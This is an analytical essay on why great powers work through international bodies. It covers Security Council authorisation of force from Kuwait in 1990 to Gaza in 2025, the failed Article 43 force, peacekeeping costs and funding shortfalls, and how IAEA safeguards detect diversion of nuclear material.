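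Vabulas and Snidal take the functional view that states choose informality when it suits the problem. Roger objects that bodies dealing with the same problem, such as money laundering, in different regions often differ in how formal they are. Based on a statistical analysis of bodies created between 1950 and 2005, he attributes a large role to domestic politics in powerful states, where officials want to keep their independence and politicians want to get round opponents of their foreign policy. If he is right, a great power may choose an informal body even when a formal one would suit the problem better. Verification is one such problem, because states may be tempted to cheat, which under the functional theory is a reason to choose a formal body.

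### Staff with authority of their own

International staff respond to orders, money and votes. In *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue that they also have authority of their own, because others regard them as experts and as impartial servants of a common purpose. Brown draws on the book when he discusses the IAEA, whose safeguards became more technical and quantitative after 1970. Detailed rules normally restrict an agent, but these gave the inspectors an objective standard and so increased their authority to make judgements.

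Cortell and Peterson argue that principal-agent theorists explain when staff can escape control but mostly assume what the staff want, such as a larger budget. Constructivists trace what staff want to their training and their organisation's culture, but say less about when they can get it. For example, WHO doctors may see themselves as trustees of public health, but they can act on that view only if member states are divided. Staff on loan from governments are less likely to share a professional outlook, which is another reason for a great power to prefer them and for other states to doubt them.

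The accounts predict different behaviour. If formal controls determine what staff do, staff should have more freedom when their principals disagree than when they are united. If Stone is right, outcomes should follow the written rules on ordinary business but depart from them in the leading state's favour on the matters it cares about most. If Barnett and Finnemore are right, staff with the same training should act alike under different controls, and should sometimes hold to a professional judgement even when they lose money or support by doing so.

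Public outcomes alone often fit more than one explanation. A great power that never overrules an inspectorate may be respecting its independence, or the inspectors may have softened their findings in advance. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare the inspectors' private assessments and early drafts with their published findings. Under Cortell and Peterson's stricter test, staff are autonomous only if they acted on their own initiative and against the intentions of the membership as a whole, and the members were unable to reverse the result.

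The inspectors in Iraq are an uncertain case by that test. UNSCOM set up new units over American and Russian objections, but individual governments' objections do not show that the whole Council was opposed. Tierney's finding that the inspectors kept to their mandate until the Council changed it fits the principal-agent account. It would count more clearly against Barnett and Finnemore if the inspectors had also obeyed a united Council against their own professional judgement.

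## Why great powers ask the Security Council to authorise force

A great power that asks the Security Council to authorise a war keeps its own forces and command, so it has little to fear from international staff, but it may lose the vote. In 1990, the United States could have driven Iraq out of Kuwait with its own forces, yet it spent nearly four months obtaining the Council's permission. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, found that the United States had obtained the endorsement of the Council, NATO or both for virtually every intervention since 1990. The Council passed seven resolutions under Chapter VII during the Cold War and more than 200 between 1990 and 2004, though most of the later ones concerned peacekeeping.

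### Showing that aims are limited

Thompson argues that a powerful state arouses suspicion when it uses force because other governments cannot tell whether it wants only what it claims to want. If they fear it has wider aims, they can withhold bases, money or cooperation on unrelated matters. A promise of restraint does little to reassure them. Going through the Council is more convincing because the state has to drop aims that other members will not support, bargain over wording, wait for a vote and then face closer scrutiny of what its forces do.

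Suppose approval brings a state foreign support worth 4 points (the numbers here are invented). A state that only wants to restore a border loses 2 points by accepting the Council's limits, while one that wants to occupy its enemy loses 6. Only the state with limited aims gains by asking, so other governments can infer from a request that the state's aims are limited. If the Council's limits were so loose that either state would lose only 2 points, both would ask, and other governments would learn nothing about their aims from the request.

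Foreign voters know little about the crisis and want to find out whether the war serves anyone besides the state proposing it. Thompson draws on research on US congressional committees, which found that a committee's advice is more informative when its members have diverse interests and are representative of the whole legislature. By this standard, a coalition of like-minded states is a poor guide because its members would probably have approved anyway. The Council's fifteen members come from every region and often disagree, so their approval should persuade more people than NATO's would. In January 2003, two-thirds of Canadians told pollsters that they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

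### A bargain about how far the strongest state may go

In *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, Voeten (2005) thinks governments and citizens want political reassurance about the consequences of a war, and doubts that they are looking for an independent judgement on whether it is right. In his account, the Council is an elite pact, a bargain among leading states about the limits of acceptable force. Other states could punish a superpower for crossing those limits, but only if enough of them acted together. A Council decision helps them coordinate because each government can see how the others voted.

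The coordination problem can be shown with two states and a superpower, again using invented numbers. If the superpower oversteps and is not stopped, each state loses 3 points. A state loses 1 point by resisting, whatever the outcome, and the superpower stops only if both resist. A state that expects the other to resist with probability r can expect −4 + 3r from resisting and −3 from doing nothing, so it resists only if r is greater than one-third. A failed vote in the Council can raise r above one-third, and approval can lower it, so the superpower has reason to seek approval even if every member votes purely out of self-interest.

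Thompson attributes the value of a vote to the diversity of the members and the restrictions they impose. Voeten instead attributes it to the consent of states that could otherwise organise resistance, though they may have consented in exchange for something unrelated to the war.

### Belief in the Council's authority

Ian Hurd gives more weight to belief. In *Legitimacy, Power, and the Symbolic Life of the UN Security Council* (2002), he observes that the Charter gives the Council vast formal powers but not the means to carry them out. Its power therefore depends on whether states regard it as legitimate. He defines legitimacy as a belief that an institution has the right to issue commands (quoted in Diplomatic Courier's *The UN Legitimacy Series, Part IV*, 2011). People who hold this belief have a reason to accept the Council's decisions even if they gain nothing by doing so.

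Belief in the Council's legitimacy can also be used against a great power. *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (Hurd 2005) examines the UN sanctions that the United States and Britain had sought against Libya over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie. Libya and the two powers all appealed to due process, the presumption of innocence and respect for international organisations, but to opposite ends. In 1998, African governments announced that they would stop observing some of the sanctions, and the United States and Britain then agreed to a trial in the Netherlands. The effect of legitimacy is hard to isolate in such cases, since a government may comply with the Council because it accepts its authority, fears punishment or finds that complying suits it (Binder et al. 2015).

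### Approval at home

The Council's support may also help a president with American voters. In *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, Chapman and Reiter (2004) studied the rise in presidential approval that often follows an international crisis, using militarised interstate disputes (in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another) from 1945 to 2001. After controlling for other influences, they found that the Council's support for a proposed use of force made this rise up to 9 percentage points larger. Other UN actions and the actions of regional security organisations had no significant effect.

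The finding held in most versions of the model, but it probably rests on a small number of approvals, because the Council rarely authorised force before 1990. The Council may also be more willing to support wars that Americans would have favoured anyway. Thompson doubts that domestic opinion was President George H. W. Bush's main reason for going to the UN in 1990, because Bush was prepared to fight without majority support at home or a favourable vote in Congress. He also thinks Americans tend to rally behind their presidents with or without an international endorsement, which is hard to reconcile with an effect as large as 9 points.

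### What the Council decided in six cases

| Case | Decision on force | Who commanded |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1990 | Resolution 678 authorised it by 12 votes to 2, with China abstaining | The United States led the main coalition |
| Kosovo, 1999 | NATO governments did not put their bombing campaign to a vote | NATO |
| Iraq, 2003 | The United States, Britain and Spain withdrew their draft | The United States |
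| Libya, 2011 | Resolution 1973 authorised it by 10 votes to 0, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining | A coalition, then NATO |
| Haiti, 2025 | Resolution 2793 authorised it by 12 votes to 0, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining | A force commander outside the UN chain of command |
| Gaza, 2025 | Resolution 2803 authorised it by 13 votes to 0, with China and Russia abstaining | An American general |

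The Council did not supply the commander in any of these cases. Permanent members that dislike an intervention have often abstained, neither blocking nor endorsing it.

### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the Council imposed a trade embargo. American and British warships could have enforced it at once. According to Thompson, President Bush waited because James Baker, his secretary of state, warned that the allies could lose the Soviet Union's support if they stopped ships without a new resolution. Goods reached Iraq for weeks, until Resolution 665 of 25 August allowed force against ships that refused inspection. China, France and the Soviet Union insisted on wording that limited the force to what specific circumstances required. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had warned that going back to the Council would restrict what the allies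 could do.

Baker spent much of November winning votes for war through concessions and side-payments. The Soviet Union wanted to give Iraq until 31 January to withdraw, while the United States wanted an earlier deadline, and they settled on a French compromise of 15 January. The delay gave Iraqi troops more time to dig in, and Bush worried that it would lead to more deaths.

In return, the United States received military or medical personnel from almost forty countries and $54 billion from foreign governments, mostly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Germany. By November, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made the Council's approval a condition of supporting an attack. President François Mitterrand of France thought the Charter's right of self-defence was legally sufficient, but told Baker that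 he needed a resolution to persuade the French public.

Bush also kept to the mandate after winning. He declared a ceasefire on 28 February 1991 with Saddam Hussein still in power, and later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond the resolutions. His explanation fits Thompson's argument that the United States gained foreign support by giving up larger aims. But it does not prove that the Council restrained him, because he also had reason to avoid the burden of an occupation and the danger of a power vacuum.

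Thompson uses the same case to argue against the legitimacy explanation. He searched 325 pages of Council speeches on four resolutions about Iraq for the words "legitimacy" and "legitimate", and found only one speaker who applied them approvingly to the Council or its decisions. Speakers preferred to describe the Council as the voice of the international community. He also notes that 75 per cent of French respondents supported the use of force, but only 42 per cent supported French participation. He argues that they should have felt more obliged to join the war if they had thought it legitimate.

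Neither test is decisive. A speaker who invokes the will of the international community may be making a claim about legitimacy without using the word, and many people accept that a war is legitimate without wanting their own country to fight it. Thompson himself thinks both information and norms probably influenced the public.

### After a refusal: Kosovo and Iraq

In 1998, the Council demanded that Yugoslavia stop its repression in Kosovo but did not authorise force. NATO governments expected Russia and China to veto any resolution authorising it, and began bombing on 24 March 1999 without one. Two days later, the Council voted 12 to 3 against a draft resolution demanding an end to the bombing. In Voeten's terms, the vote gave Russia good reason to think that few other members would join it in resisting NATO, though it did not amount to authorisation.

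Thompson notes that the need to keep NATO's members united affected the details and intensity of the bombing. An alliance can therefore constrain a great power in some of the same ways as the Council, although its approval is less reassuring to states outside it. When the bombing ended in June, NATO governments returned to the Council, which voted 14 to 0, with China abstaining, to authorise a NATO-led force to keep the peace.

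In November 2002, the Council voted unanimously to give Saddam Hussein a final opportunity to disarm, and weapons inspectors returned to Iraq. The resolution did not expressly authorise war, so the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second one. They withdrew it on 17 March 2003 when they could not get it passed, and the invasion began within days.

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without winning the Council's approval, which made it harder for other governments to help. On 1 March, before the invasion, Turkey's parliament failed to approve the deployment of American ground troops who would have opened a northern front. A Turkish diplomat later told Thompson that a resolution would have given the government "something to work with domestically". The United States also had difficulty finding partners for peacekeeping and reconstruction, and in October it obtained the Council's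 authorisation for a multinational force in occupied Iraq.

*Channels of Power* (Thompson 2010) extends Thompson's study of the Gulf War to the sanctions of the 1990s and the 2003 invasion. About 70 per cent of western Europeans supported intervention in 1990, compared with 19 per cent of Europeans polled in January 2003. This contrast exaggerates the Council's effect, because the earlier war reversed an invasion and the later one overthrew a government. Polls that asked the same people about the same war with and without UN authorisation are better evidence. In a Gallup International poll, also from January 2003, the prospect of authorisation increased support by 30 to 50 per cent in most European Union countries, according to Thompson's summary. However, some respondents who made UN authorisation their condition may have expected the UN to refuse.

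### Libya and the limits of a mandate

On 17 March 2011, Resolution 1973 authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians but ruled out an occupation force. France, Britain and the United States began air strikes two days later, and NATO took command by the end of the month. The campaign continued until rebels captured and killed Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, in October. Russia and China complained that NATO had used a mandate for protecting civilians to overthrow a government.

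Russia and China could not end the Libya mandate early, because the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed the necessary resolution. Scrutiny in the Council exposed the disagreement but could not settle it, which weakens Thompson's claim that a mandate binds a powerful state. Russia and China retaliated in the next crisis. On 4 October 2011, they vetoed a draft resolution condemning Syria's repression of protesters, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya in explaining his vote.

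An expiry date gives doubtful members more control, because the intervening states need another vote to continue. The Council first authorised the force in Haiti for twelve months. The Gaza authorisation lasts until 31 December 2027, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work.

### Haiti and Gaza

In Haiti and Gaza, the United States wanted the Council's approval mainly so that other governments would supply soldiers. In Resolution 2793, adopted on 30 September 2025, the Council turned a Kenyan-led police mission in Haiti into a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550 people. A new UN office would provide logistics, but the UN would not command the force. The Kenyan-led mission had deployed only about 1,000 of its planned 2,500 personnel, a shortfall that a larger authorised strength could not by itself fix.

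The International Stabilization Force that Resolution 2803 authorised for Gaza has a broader mandate, including securing the borders, protecting civilians, training Palestinian police and ensuring that the territory is demilitarised. Governments considering sending troops or money feared that without the Council's approval they would appear to be assisting Israel's occupation. Security Council Report noted that many Council members had questions about the American plan during the negotiations, and Russia's representative called it a "pig in a poke". The Council nevertheless endorsed the plan unchanged.

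The Council imposed so few restrictions in return for its approval that the vote was little evidence of American intentions. The vote fits Voeten's account better. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and other Arab and Muslim governments had helped to negotiate the plan and supported the resolution. By vetoing it, Russia or China would have opposed the governments whose help they would have needed most to organise resistance to the United States.

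Approval did not bring troops quickly. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. aims for international Gaza force deployment early next year, officials say* reported in December 2025 that American officials expected a deployment as early as the following month and that Indonesia said it was ready to send up to 20,000 people. Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?* said that Israel's security cabinet reportedly approved a limited deployment in July 2026, but that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu put it on hold under pressure from far-right ministers. The cabinet approved a pilot deployment on 29 November. Four days later, the force's commander, Major General Jasper Jeffers of the United States, said up to 500 personnel would enter an Israeli-controlled area within 60 days. Khaleej Times' *Multinational peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days* (2026)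 reported that Morocco, Kosovo and Albania would send the first troops and that no American troops would enter Gaza.

Israel also described the force's sole mission as disarming Hamas, a much narrower task than the mandate set out. Hamas had agreed during the summer to hand over its weapons, but Israel had not accepted the agreement because it required Israeli troops to withdraw in stages. Arab News reported that the Board of Peace's envoy warned in a letter of 24 November that the board would return its mandate if Israel did not meet its ceasefire commitments. Governments could lawfully send troops, but in practice they still needed the consent of Israel, whose army controlled the entry points.

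### Force without a request

The United States did not ask the Council to authorise its operations against Iran in 2025 or Venezuela in 2026, although Thompson had written in 2006 that intervention without some effort to gain approval was "virtually obsolete". On 22 June 2025, it bombed three Iranian nuclear sites and told the Council that the strikes were collective self-defence. On 3 January 2026, its forces struck Venezuela and seized President Nicolás Maduro. It described the seizure as law enforcement.

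Both operations relied on surprise, which a public debate would have destroyed, and neither required a foreign army. Russia or China would probably have vetoed a request anyway. Thompson allows that a state may bypass the Council when it expects little political damage or cannot tolerate the constraints. Both operations fit this exception, but they also show that it is broader than he suggested.

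In these cases, a great power has most reason to ask the Council for authorisation when it needs other governments' territory, money or soldiers, can state aims that the other permanent members will tolerate, and has time to wait. The United States needed help in 2003, but it wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government and would not delay the invasion until a majority of the Council agreed. In Kosovo, NATO had enough support among its own members to proceed without the Council.

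### Whether approval follows decisions already made

A sceptic could say that the Council merely records what governments have already decided. On 8 November 1990, three weeks before the vote on Resolution 678, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would roughly double American forces in the Gulf. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq without the Council's approval. Neither case suggests that the Council determines whether a great power fights.

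Thompson replies that the Council influenced what other governments did. King Fahd of Saudi Arabia initially resisted American assistance, and as late as October 1990 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev rejected the use of force. Their hesitation makes it hard to argue that the coalition already existed and its members simply voted to approve their own action. But many of the same governments demanded side-payments, and some might have joined for those alone.

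Governments also tend to avoid votes they expect to lose. NATO did not propose a resolution authorising the bombing of Yugoslavia, and the United States and its allies withdrew their draft resolution on Iraq. The wars the Council has approved are therefore disproportionately ones that already had wide support, so a simple comparison with unauthorised wars will overstate the effect of its approval.

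## Why the great powers gave the UN no army but pay for peacekeepers

The founders of the UN expected the Security Council to have forces pledged by member states, rather than rely on coalitions. Under Article 43 of the Charter, every member undertakes to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available to the Council "on its call". Each government was to agree the numbers and types of forces with the Council in a special agreement. The next four articles of the United Nations' *Chapter VII* describe how the system would work. A state outside the Council could take part in decisions about the use of its own troops (Article 44). Members would keep air force units ready for urgent action (Article 45), and the Council would plan the use of force with the help of the Military Staff Committee (Article 46). The Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, would also provide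 strategic direction for the forces (Article 47).

The soldiers would have stayed in their national armies, and each permanent member could have vetoed any use of them. A permanent member therefore had little reason to fear that the Council would turn the force against it, and more reason to worry about how much the other four would contribute and where they would station their forces.

### The deadlock of 1946–48

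In February 1946, the Council made Article 43 the Military Staff Committee's first task. The Committee delivered 41 draft articles on 30 April 1947, and the United Nations' *Article 43* reprints them with notes on who accepted each. All five delegations agreed on 25 of the articles. The permanent members would supply most of the forces at first, and each contingent would keep its own commander, who could communicate directly with his government. The Soviet Union accepted two more articles conditionally, and the other 14 remained in dispute.

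| Question | Soviet position | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each permanent member's share | Equal in overall strength and in composition, unless the Council allowed an exception | "Comparable" overall, with different mixes of land, sea and air forces |
| Bases | Facilities and rights of passage, under a specific agreement with each state | A general guarantee of passage and of the use of available bases |
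| Where forces wait until called | In their own country, except in former enemy states | Wherever their country has a legal right to keep them |
| Withdrawal after an operation | Home within 30 to 90 days, unless the Council decides otherwise | As soon as possible, on dates that the Council sets |

Britain and China shared all four American positions. France shared those on contributions and withdrawal but proposed its own terms for bases and stationing.

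The Soviet rule on shares would have limited every permanent member to what the weakest of the five could match. If one of them could spare only 50 bombers, the five together would have supplied 250, however many the United States had. The American rule would have allowed a stronger force, but the United States could have supplied most of its aircraft and ships. Each government preferred the rule that helped its own position relative to the other, as Grieco's argument about relative gains would predict. The dispute also held up agreement on the total size of the force, because the Soviet delegation would accept the articles on size only if the others accepted equal shares.

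The veto would have made the two texts on withdrawal work in opposite ways, though they look similar. Under the American text, troops stayed until the Council set a date, so one permanent member could have kept them in place by vetoing every date. The Soviet text sent them home automatically unless the Council extended their stay, and one permanent member could have vetoed any extension.

The Council provisionally adopted the agreed articles in June 1947 but did not settle the question of shares. It last discussed the report on 15 July 1947 and never reached the articles on bases or withdrawal. The Committee went on meeting, but the Council was still unable to agree on "certain vital issues", according to a 1948 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. No government has ever signed an agreement under Article 43.

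### Korea, 1950

When North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, the UN Security Council had no forces to call on. It could still act because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings to protest the Nationalist government's hold on China's seat. On 7 July, in Resolution 84, the Council recommended that members place their troops under a unified command led by the United States. It asked the United States to choose the commander, allowed him to fly the UN flag and requested reports on the operation. President Harry Truman appointed General Douglas MacArthur the next day. The Military Staff Committee had no part in directing the war.

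In principal-agent terms, the great power had become the agent, but it was also a principal and could veto any attempt to take the command back. The Council set no end date, and the command still exists under an American general.

The Soviet Union returned to the Council in August 1950 and could again block its decisions. In November, the General Assembly recommended that members keep units ready for UN service and asked the Council to take up Article 43 again. The Council never considered the request.

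### What made peacekeeping acceptable

The Charter does not mention peacekeeping. The UN began with unarmed observers in 1948 and sent its first armed force in 1956, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt during the Suez crisis. Britain and France vetoed action in the Security Council, so the General Assembly created the force to supervise the ceasefire and the withdrawal of the invading armies. Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General, accepted no troops from the permanent members.

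He also sent the force only with Egypt's consent. In May 1967 Egypt changed its mind and told the peacekeepers to leave. The Secretary-General withdrew them, and war with Israel began within weeks. The need for consent makes the UN less likely to send soldiers against a great power or its close ally. It also means that peacekeepers cannot do the job intended for forces under Article 43, which was to stop an aggressor.

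Peacekeepers traditionally used force only to defend themselves, though in later missions they could also use it to defend their mandate or civilians. In 2015, a UN panel advised that the Security Council should authorise offensive operations only in exceptional circumstances and leave counterterrorism to others, according to *UN Peacekeeping* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor. A force limited in this way poses little threat to a permanent member's army.

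The Council also keeps peacekeepers on short mandates, which it generally renews and adjusts once or twice a year, as GAO's *UN Peacekeeping Operations* (2019) explains. A mission ends unless the Council passes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. In effect, the Council adopted the Soviet position of 1947 that troops should go home unless the Council decides otherwise.

Taking troops mostly from smaller states removed the quarrel over equal shares, because no great power had to accept a rival's troops in a disputed area under the UN flag. There have been exceptions, including British troops in Cyprus and French troops in Lebanon. The smaller states had their own reasons to volunteer, since the UN pays them a standard rate for each soldier and, according to American officials who spoke to GAO, the missions help to professionalise their armies.

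The great powers sometimes accepted peacekeeping missions but refused to pay for them. The Soviet Union refused to pay for the Suez force, and both it and France refused to pay for the operation that the UN began in the Congo in 1960. In 1962, the International Court of Justice advised that the costs were expenses of the organisation, which members must share, but the two governments still refused to pay.

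### Who pays and who serves

The General Assembly sets each member's share of the peacekeeping budget every three years and charges the permanent members extra for their special responsibility for peace. The United States' share is more than 26 per cent and China's is nearly 24 per cent, according to TRT World's *UN to cut quarter of peacekeepers worldwide amid funding shortfall*. Britain and France each have a share of a little under 5 per cent, and Russia has less than 3 per cent.

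The permanent members supply few of the peacekeepers. In July 2019 they provided under 5 per cent, and China sent more than the other four combined, according to GZERO Media's *Graphic Truth*. The United States had 56 people in UN missions in October 2017. Britain had 249 in December 2025, about 0.5 per cent of the total, according to the United Nations' *Contribution of Uniformed Personnel to UN by Country and Personnel Type* (2026). France had 609 in February 2026, or slightly over 1 per cent, by United Nations figures. The largest military contingents come from Uganda, Nepal, Bangladesh and India, each with more than 4,000 soldiers, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures reported in Defense News' *Peacekeeping troop numbers fall to lowest in at least 25 years* (2026). The SIPRI figures include missions that the UN does not run.

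China's role has changed more than any other permanent member's. After the People's Republic took over China's seat in 1971, it took no part in votes on peacekeeping for a decade and refused to pay. It first voted for a mission in 1981 and started paying soon afterwards. It sent its first military observers in 1990, engineers to Cambodia in 1992 and infantry to Mali in 2013. Its share of the peacekeeping budget rose mostly because the General Assembly bases shares on the size of each economy, but it chose to send troops.

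### What the United States saves

In a 2018 report, GAO tried to measure what the United States gains from this arrangement. It estimated what an American operation about the size of the UN mission in the Central African Republic (MINUSCA) would have cost over that mission's first 39 months, from April 2014 to June 2017.

GAO matched the UN's deployment figures with American units, including ten infantry units, several helicopter units and a hospital. The Department of Defense and the institute that maintains its cost model then estimated the cost of the military force of 11,495. GAO based the civilian costs on State Department salaries and allowances. It counted only costs that the operation would add, so it included reservists' pay but not the regular pay of active-duty soldiers.

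| Cost in millions of dollars | American operation (estimate) | UN mission (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel and support | 1,876 | 1,059 |
| Transport | 1,342 | 261 |
| Facilities | 1,137 | 292 |
| Civilian staff | 750 | 435 |
| Civilian police | 167 | 41 |
| Medical care | 132 | 8 |
| Other | 285 | 273 |
| Total | 5,690 | 2,370 |

The United States contributed about $700 million to MINUSCA in that period, so acting alone would have cost it roughly $5 billion more. Other governments' contributions account for about $1.7 billion of that difference, and the UN's lower costs, especially for transport and facilities, account for the remaining $3.3 billion. American forces would have flown in water from Italy, for example, at a cost of nearly $700 million. Even without that expense, the American operation would have cost about twice as much as the UN's.

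GAO warned that one case does not represent all missions and that the United States might organise such an operation quite differently. The comparison leaves out the salaries that governments pay the troops and police they lend to the UN, which makes the UN look cheaper than it is. The American operation also looks cheaper than it is, because GAO could not price office space or diplomatic security. The comparison does not measure how well either force would have protected civilians. Officials told GAO that local people would be more likely to accept the UN as impartial, while an American force would deploy faster and have better intelligence and clearer command.

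The largest uncertainty is what the United States would have done without the UN. Judged by cost alone, a government that valued order in the Central African Republic at between $0.7 billion and $5.7 billion would pay for the UN mission but never send its own. That government would gain some influence over a conflict it would otherwise have left alone, but it would not save $5 billion, because it would not have spent that money. The saving was more real in Haiti, where American troops had already intervened in 2004. In an earlier comparison, summarised in RAND's *UN Peacekeeping Is a Good Deal for the US* (2017), GAO estimated the cost of a 14-month American operation there at $876 million. The American contribution to the UN mission was $116 million.

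### When a main payer loses interest

Even a cheap share of a UN mission can seem too expensive to a government that places little value on the mission. For the 2017 fiscal year, Congress capped payments at 25 per cent of peacekeeping costs, although the American share was about 28.5 per cent. In August 2025, President Trump cancelled about $800 million that Congress had approved, and the White House proposed paying nothing in 2026. TRT World put American arrears at more than $2.8 billion that autumn, though the United States said it would soon pay $680 million.

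UN peacekeeping began its financial year in July 2025 with a shortfall of $2 billion, more than a third of the $5.6 billion it had expected to raise. It cut spending by 15 per cent and personnel by about a quarter, according to SIPRI figures in The National's *Global peacekeeper numbers at lowest point in 25 years* (2026). The United Nations (2025) counted 61,201 soldiers and police in its missions in December 2024 and 49,251 a year later. In June 2017 there had been 95,544.

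Withholding money gave the United States little control over where the cuts fell. The White House had complained of failures in Lebanon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali, where the mission had already closed in 2023, but the UN planned cuts across 11 missions.

A 75-year-old accounting rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money to its members, even money they had never paid. In a simplified example, missions have a budget of 100, and one member that owes 26 pays nothing. The UN collects and spends 74, then has to treat the missing 26 as unspent and credit it to all members in proportion to their dues. The members that paid are credited with 19 of the 26, so they owe 19 less the next year. If the same member withholds again, the UN collects only 55.

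On 30 June 2026, the General Assembly suspended this rule for a four-year trial, so the UN will return only money it holds. Without the change, the UN would have had to give up $900 million of peacekeeping funds in July 2027, its controller said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The reform stops an unpaid bill from causing a second shortage, but it does not make up the original one.

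No other great power has made up the difference. SIPRI judged China and Europe unwilling or unable to sustain the system. In mid-2026 China was late with $428 million of its dues to the UN's regular budget, according to The National's *UN member states approve budget reform to ease ‘Kafkaesque’ cash crisis* (2026). The Council has not created a new UN-led peacekeeping mission since 2014. In 2024 the United States wanted one for Haiti, which would have spread the cost among all UN members, but opponents, chiefly China and Russia, blocked it, according to Asianet Newsable's *How Funding Cuts, Global Rivalries Are Weakening UN Peacekeeping Worldwide*.

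The United States used a mandate renewal to end the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL). The force had been there since 1978, and after the 2006 war the Council expanded its mandate to help keep Hezbollah's armed infrastructure out of the south. When the mandate came up for renewal in August 2025, the United States demanded that the force close. Keeping it open required a new resolution, which the United States could veto, whereas in Libya it was the campaign's opponents who had needed a new resolution. UNIFIL's supporters settled for Resolution 2790, adopted unanimously, which extended the mandate one last time, to 31 December 2026.

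The American objection was about performance as well as money. Israel had long argued that UNIFIL let Hezbollah build up its arsenal near the border, and in November 2026 the Israeli army reported weapons stockpiles 100 to 250 metres from UN positions. UNIFIL's commander replied that disarming Hezbollah was not his mission's job, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Lebanon faces security vacuum as UNIFIL withdrawal looms*. Both could be right, since the limits on force that make a mission acceptable to governments also prevent it from disarming a militia that refuses to cooperate.

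UNIFIL's 7,500 peacekeepers are due to start leaving on 1 January 2027, and Israeli troops still occupy part of southern Lebanon. Lebanon wants another international force to take over, but the United States and Israel oppose one (Israel National News, *UNIFIL warns of fragile security situation ahead of January 2027 withdrawal*). In November, the Security Council expressed support for UNIFIL without naming a replacement (Kossaify, 2026, *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*).

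## Why great powers let the IAEA inspect other states

IAEA inspectors work under agreements that last as long as a state belongs to the NPT, and no permanent member of the Security Council can end those agreements with a veto, whereas peacekeepers leave when the Council lets their mandate lapse. Since the nuclear-weapon states need not accept inspections themselves, the great powers get a check on almost every other state, but they risk the inspectors reporting unwelcome findings.

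### From declaration to referral

A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The operators keep accounts of what enters and leaves each plant, and inspectors compare these with their own measurements. The basic sum is:

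material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In an invented example, a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and ends with 117 kg. Three kilograms are unaccounted for, but the gap could be measurement error, which no plant can eliminate. If the standard error of the calculated gap is 2 kg, inspectors could set an alarm at 3.3 kg. A plant that had diverted nothing would trigger it about one year in twenty, and a diversion of 8 kg would trigger it about 99 per cent of the time. A much larger plant might have a standard error of 80 kg. To keep false alarms equally rare, inspectors would have to set the alarm at 132 kg, and a diversion of 8 kg would trigger it only 6 per cent of the time.

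Inspectors therefore need more than accounts. They put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras to record what happens between visits. While the seals hold and the cameras run, the IAEA has what it calls continuity of knowledge, and inspectors do not have to measure the same material again. Inspectors also visit plants to weigh and sample material, and the agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere if a state's information is inconsistent.

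If the evidence points to a violation, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member governments, none with a veto. The Board votes on whether the state has failed to comply. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute says the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, but ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the Board has considerable discretion over when to report. In Iran's case, it put off the report three times after finding non-compliance.

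| Step | What IAEA staff decide | What governments decide |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Whether it is correct and complete | The inspected state writes it |
| Accounts, seals and cameras | What to measure, seal and film, within the state's agreement | The state runs the plants and keeps the books |
| Inspection | When to go and what to sample | The state can reject individual inspectors, and other states choose what intelligence to share |
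| Finding | What evidence to report | The Board votes on non-compliance |
| Response | Nothing | The Security Council, or governments on their own, choose whether to impose sanctions or use force |

Governments delegate the gathering of evidence to the IAEA's staff but pool the authority to judge it. A great power that loses a vote on the Board can still block any punishment in the Security Council.

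### How much material, and how soon

The model agreement that the Board approved in 1971 gives inspectors a precise aim, the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA judges timeliness by how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts.

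| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Usual goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three months to a year | One year |

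Critics have long argued that the quantities are too large, since the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kg of plutonium. A detection goal of one month also gives other governments little warning if the state needs only ten days to finish a weapon.

The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. That stock contained at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Iran also had 6,024 kg enriched up to 5 per cent, which weighed almost fourteen times as much but came to only about four significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60 per cent material before the war, so the agency knew what Iran had until it lost access.

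### Why Washington and Moscow both wanted inspections

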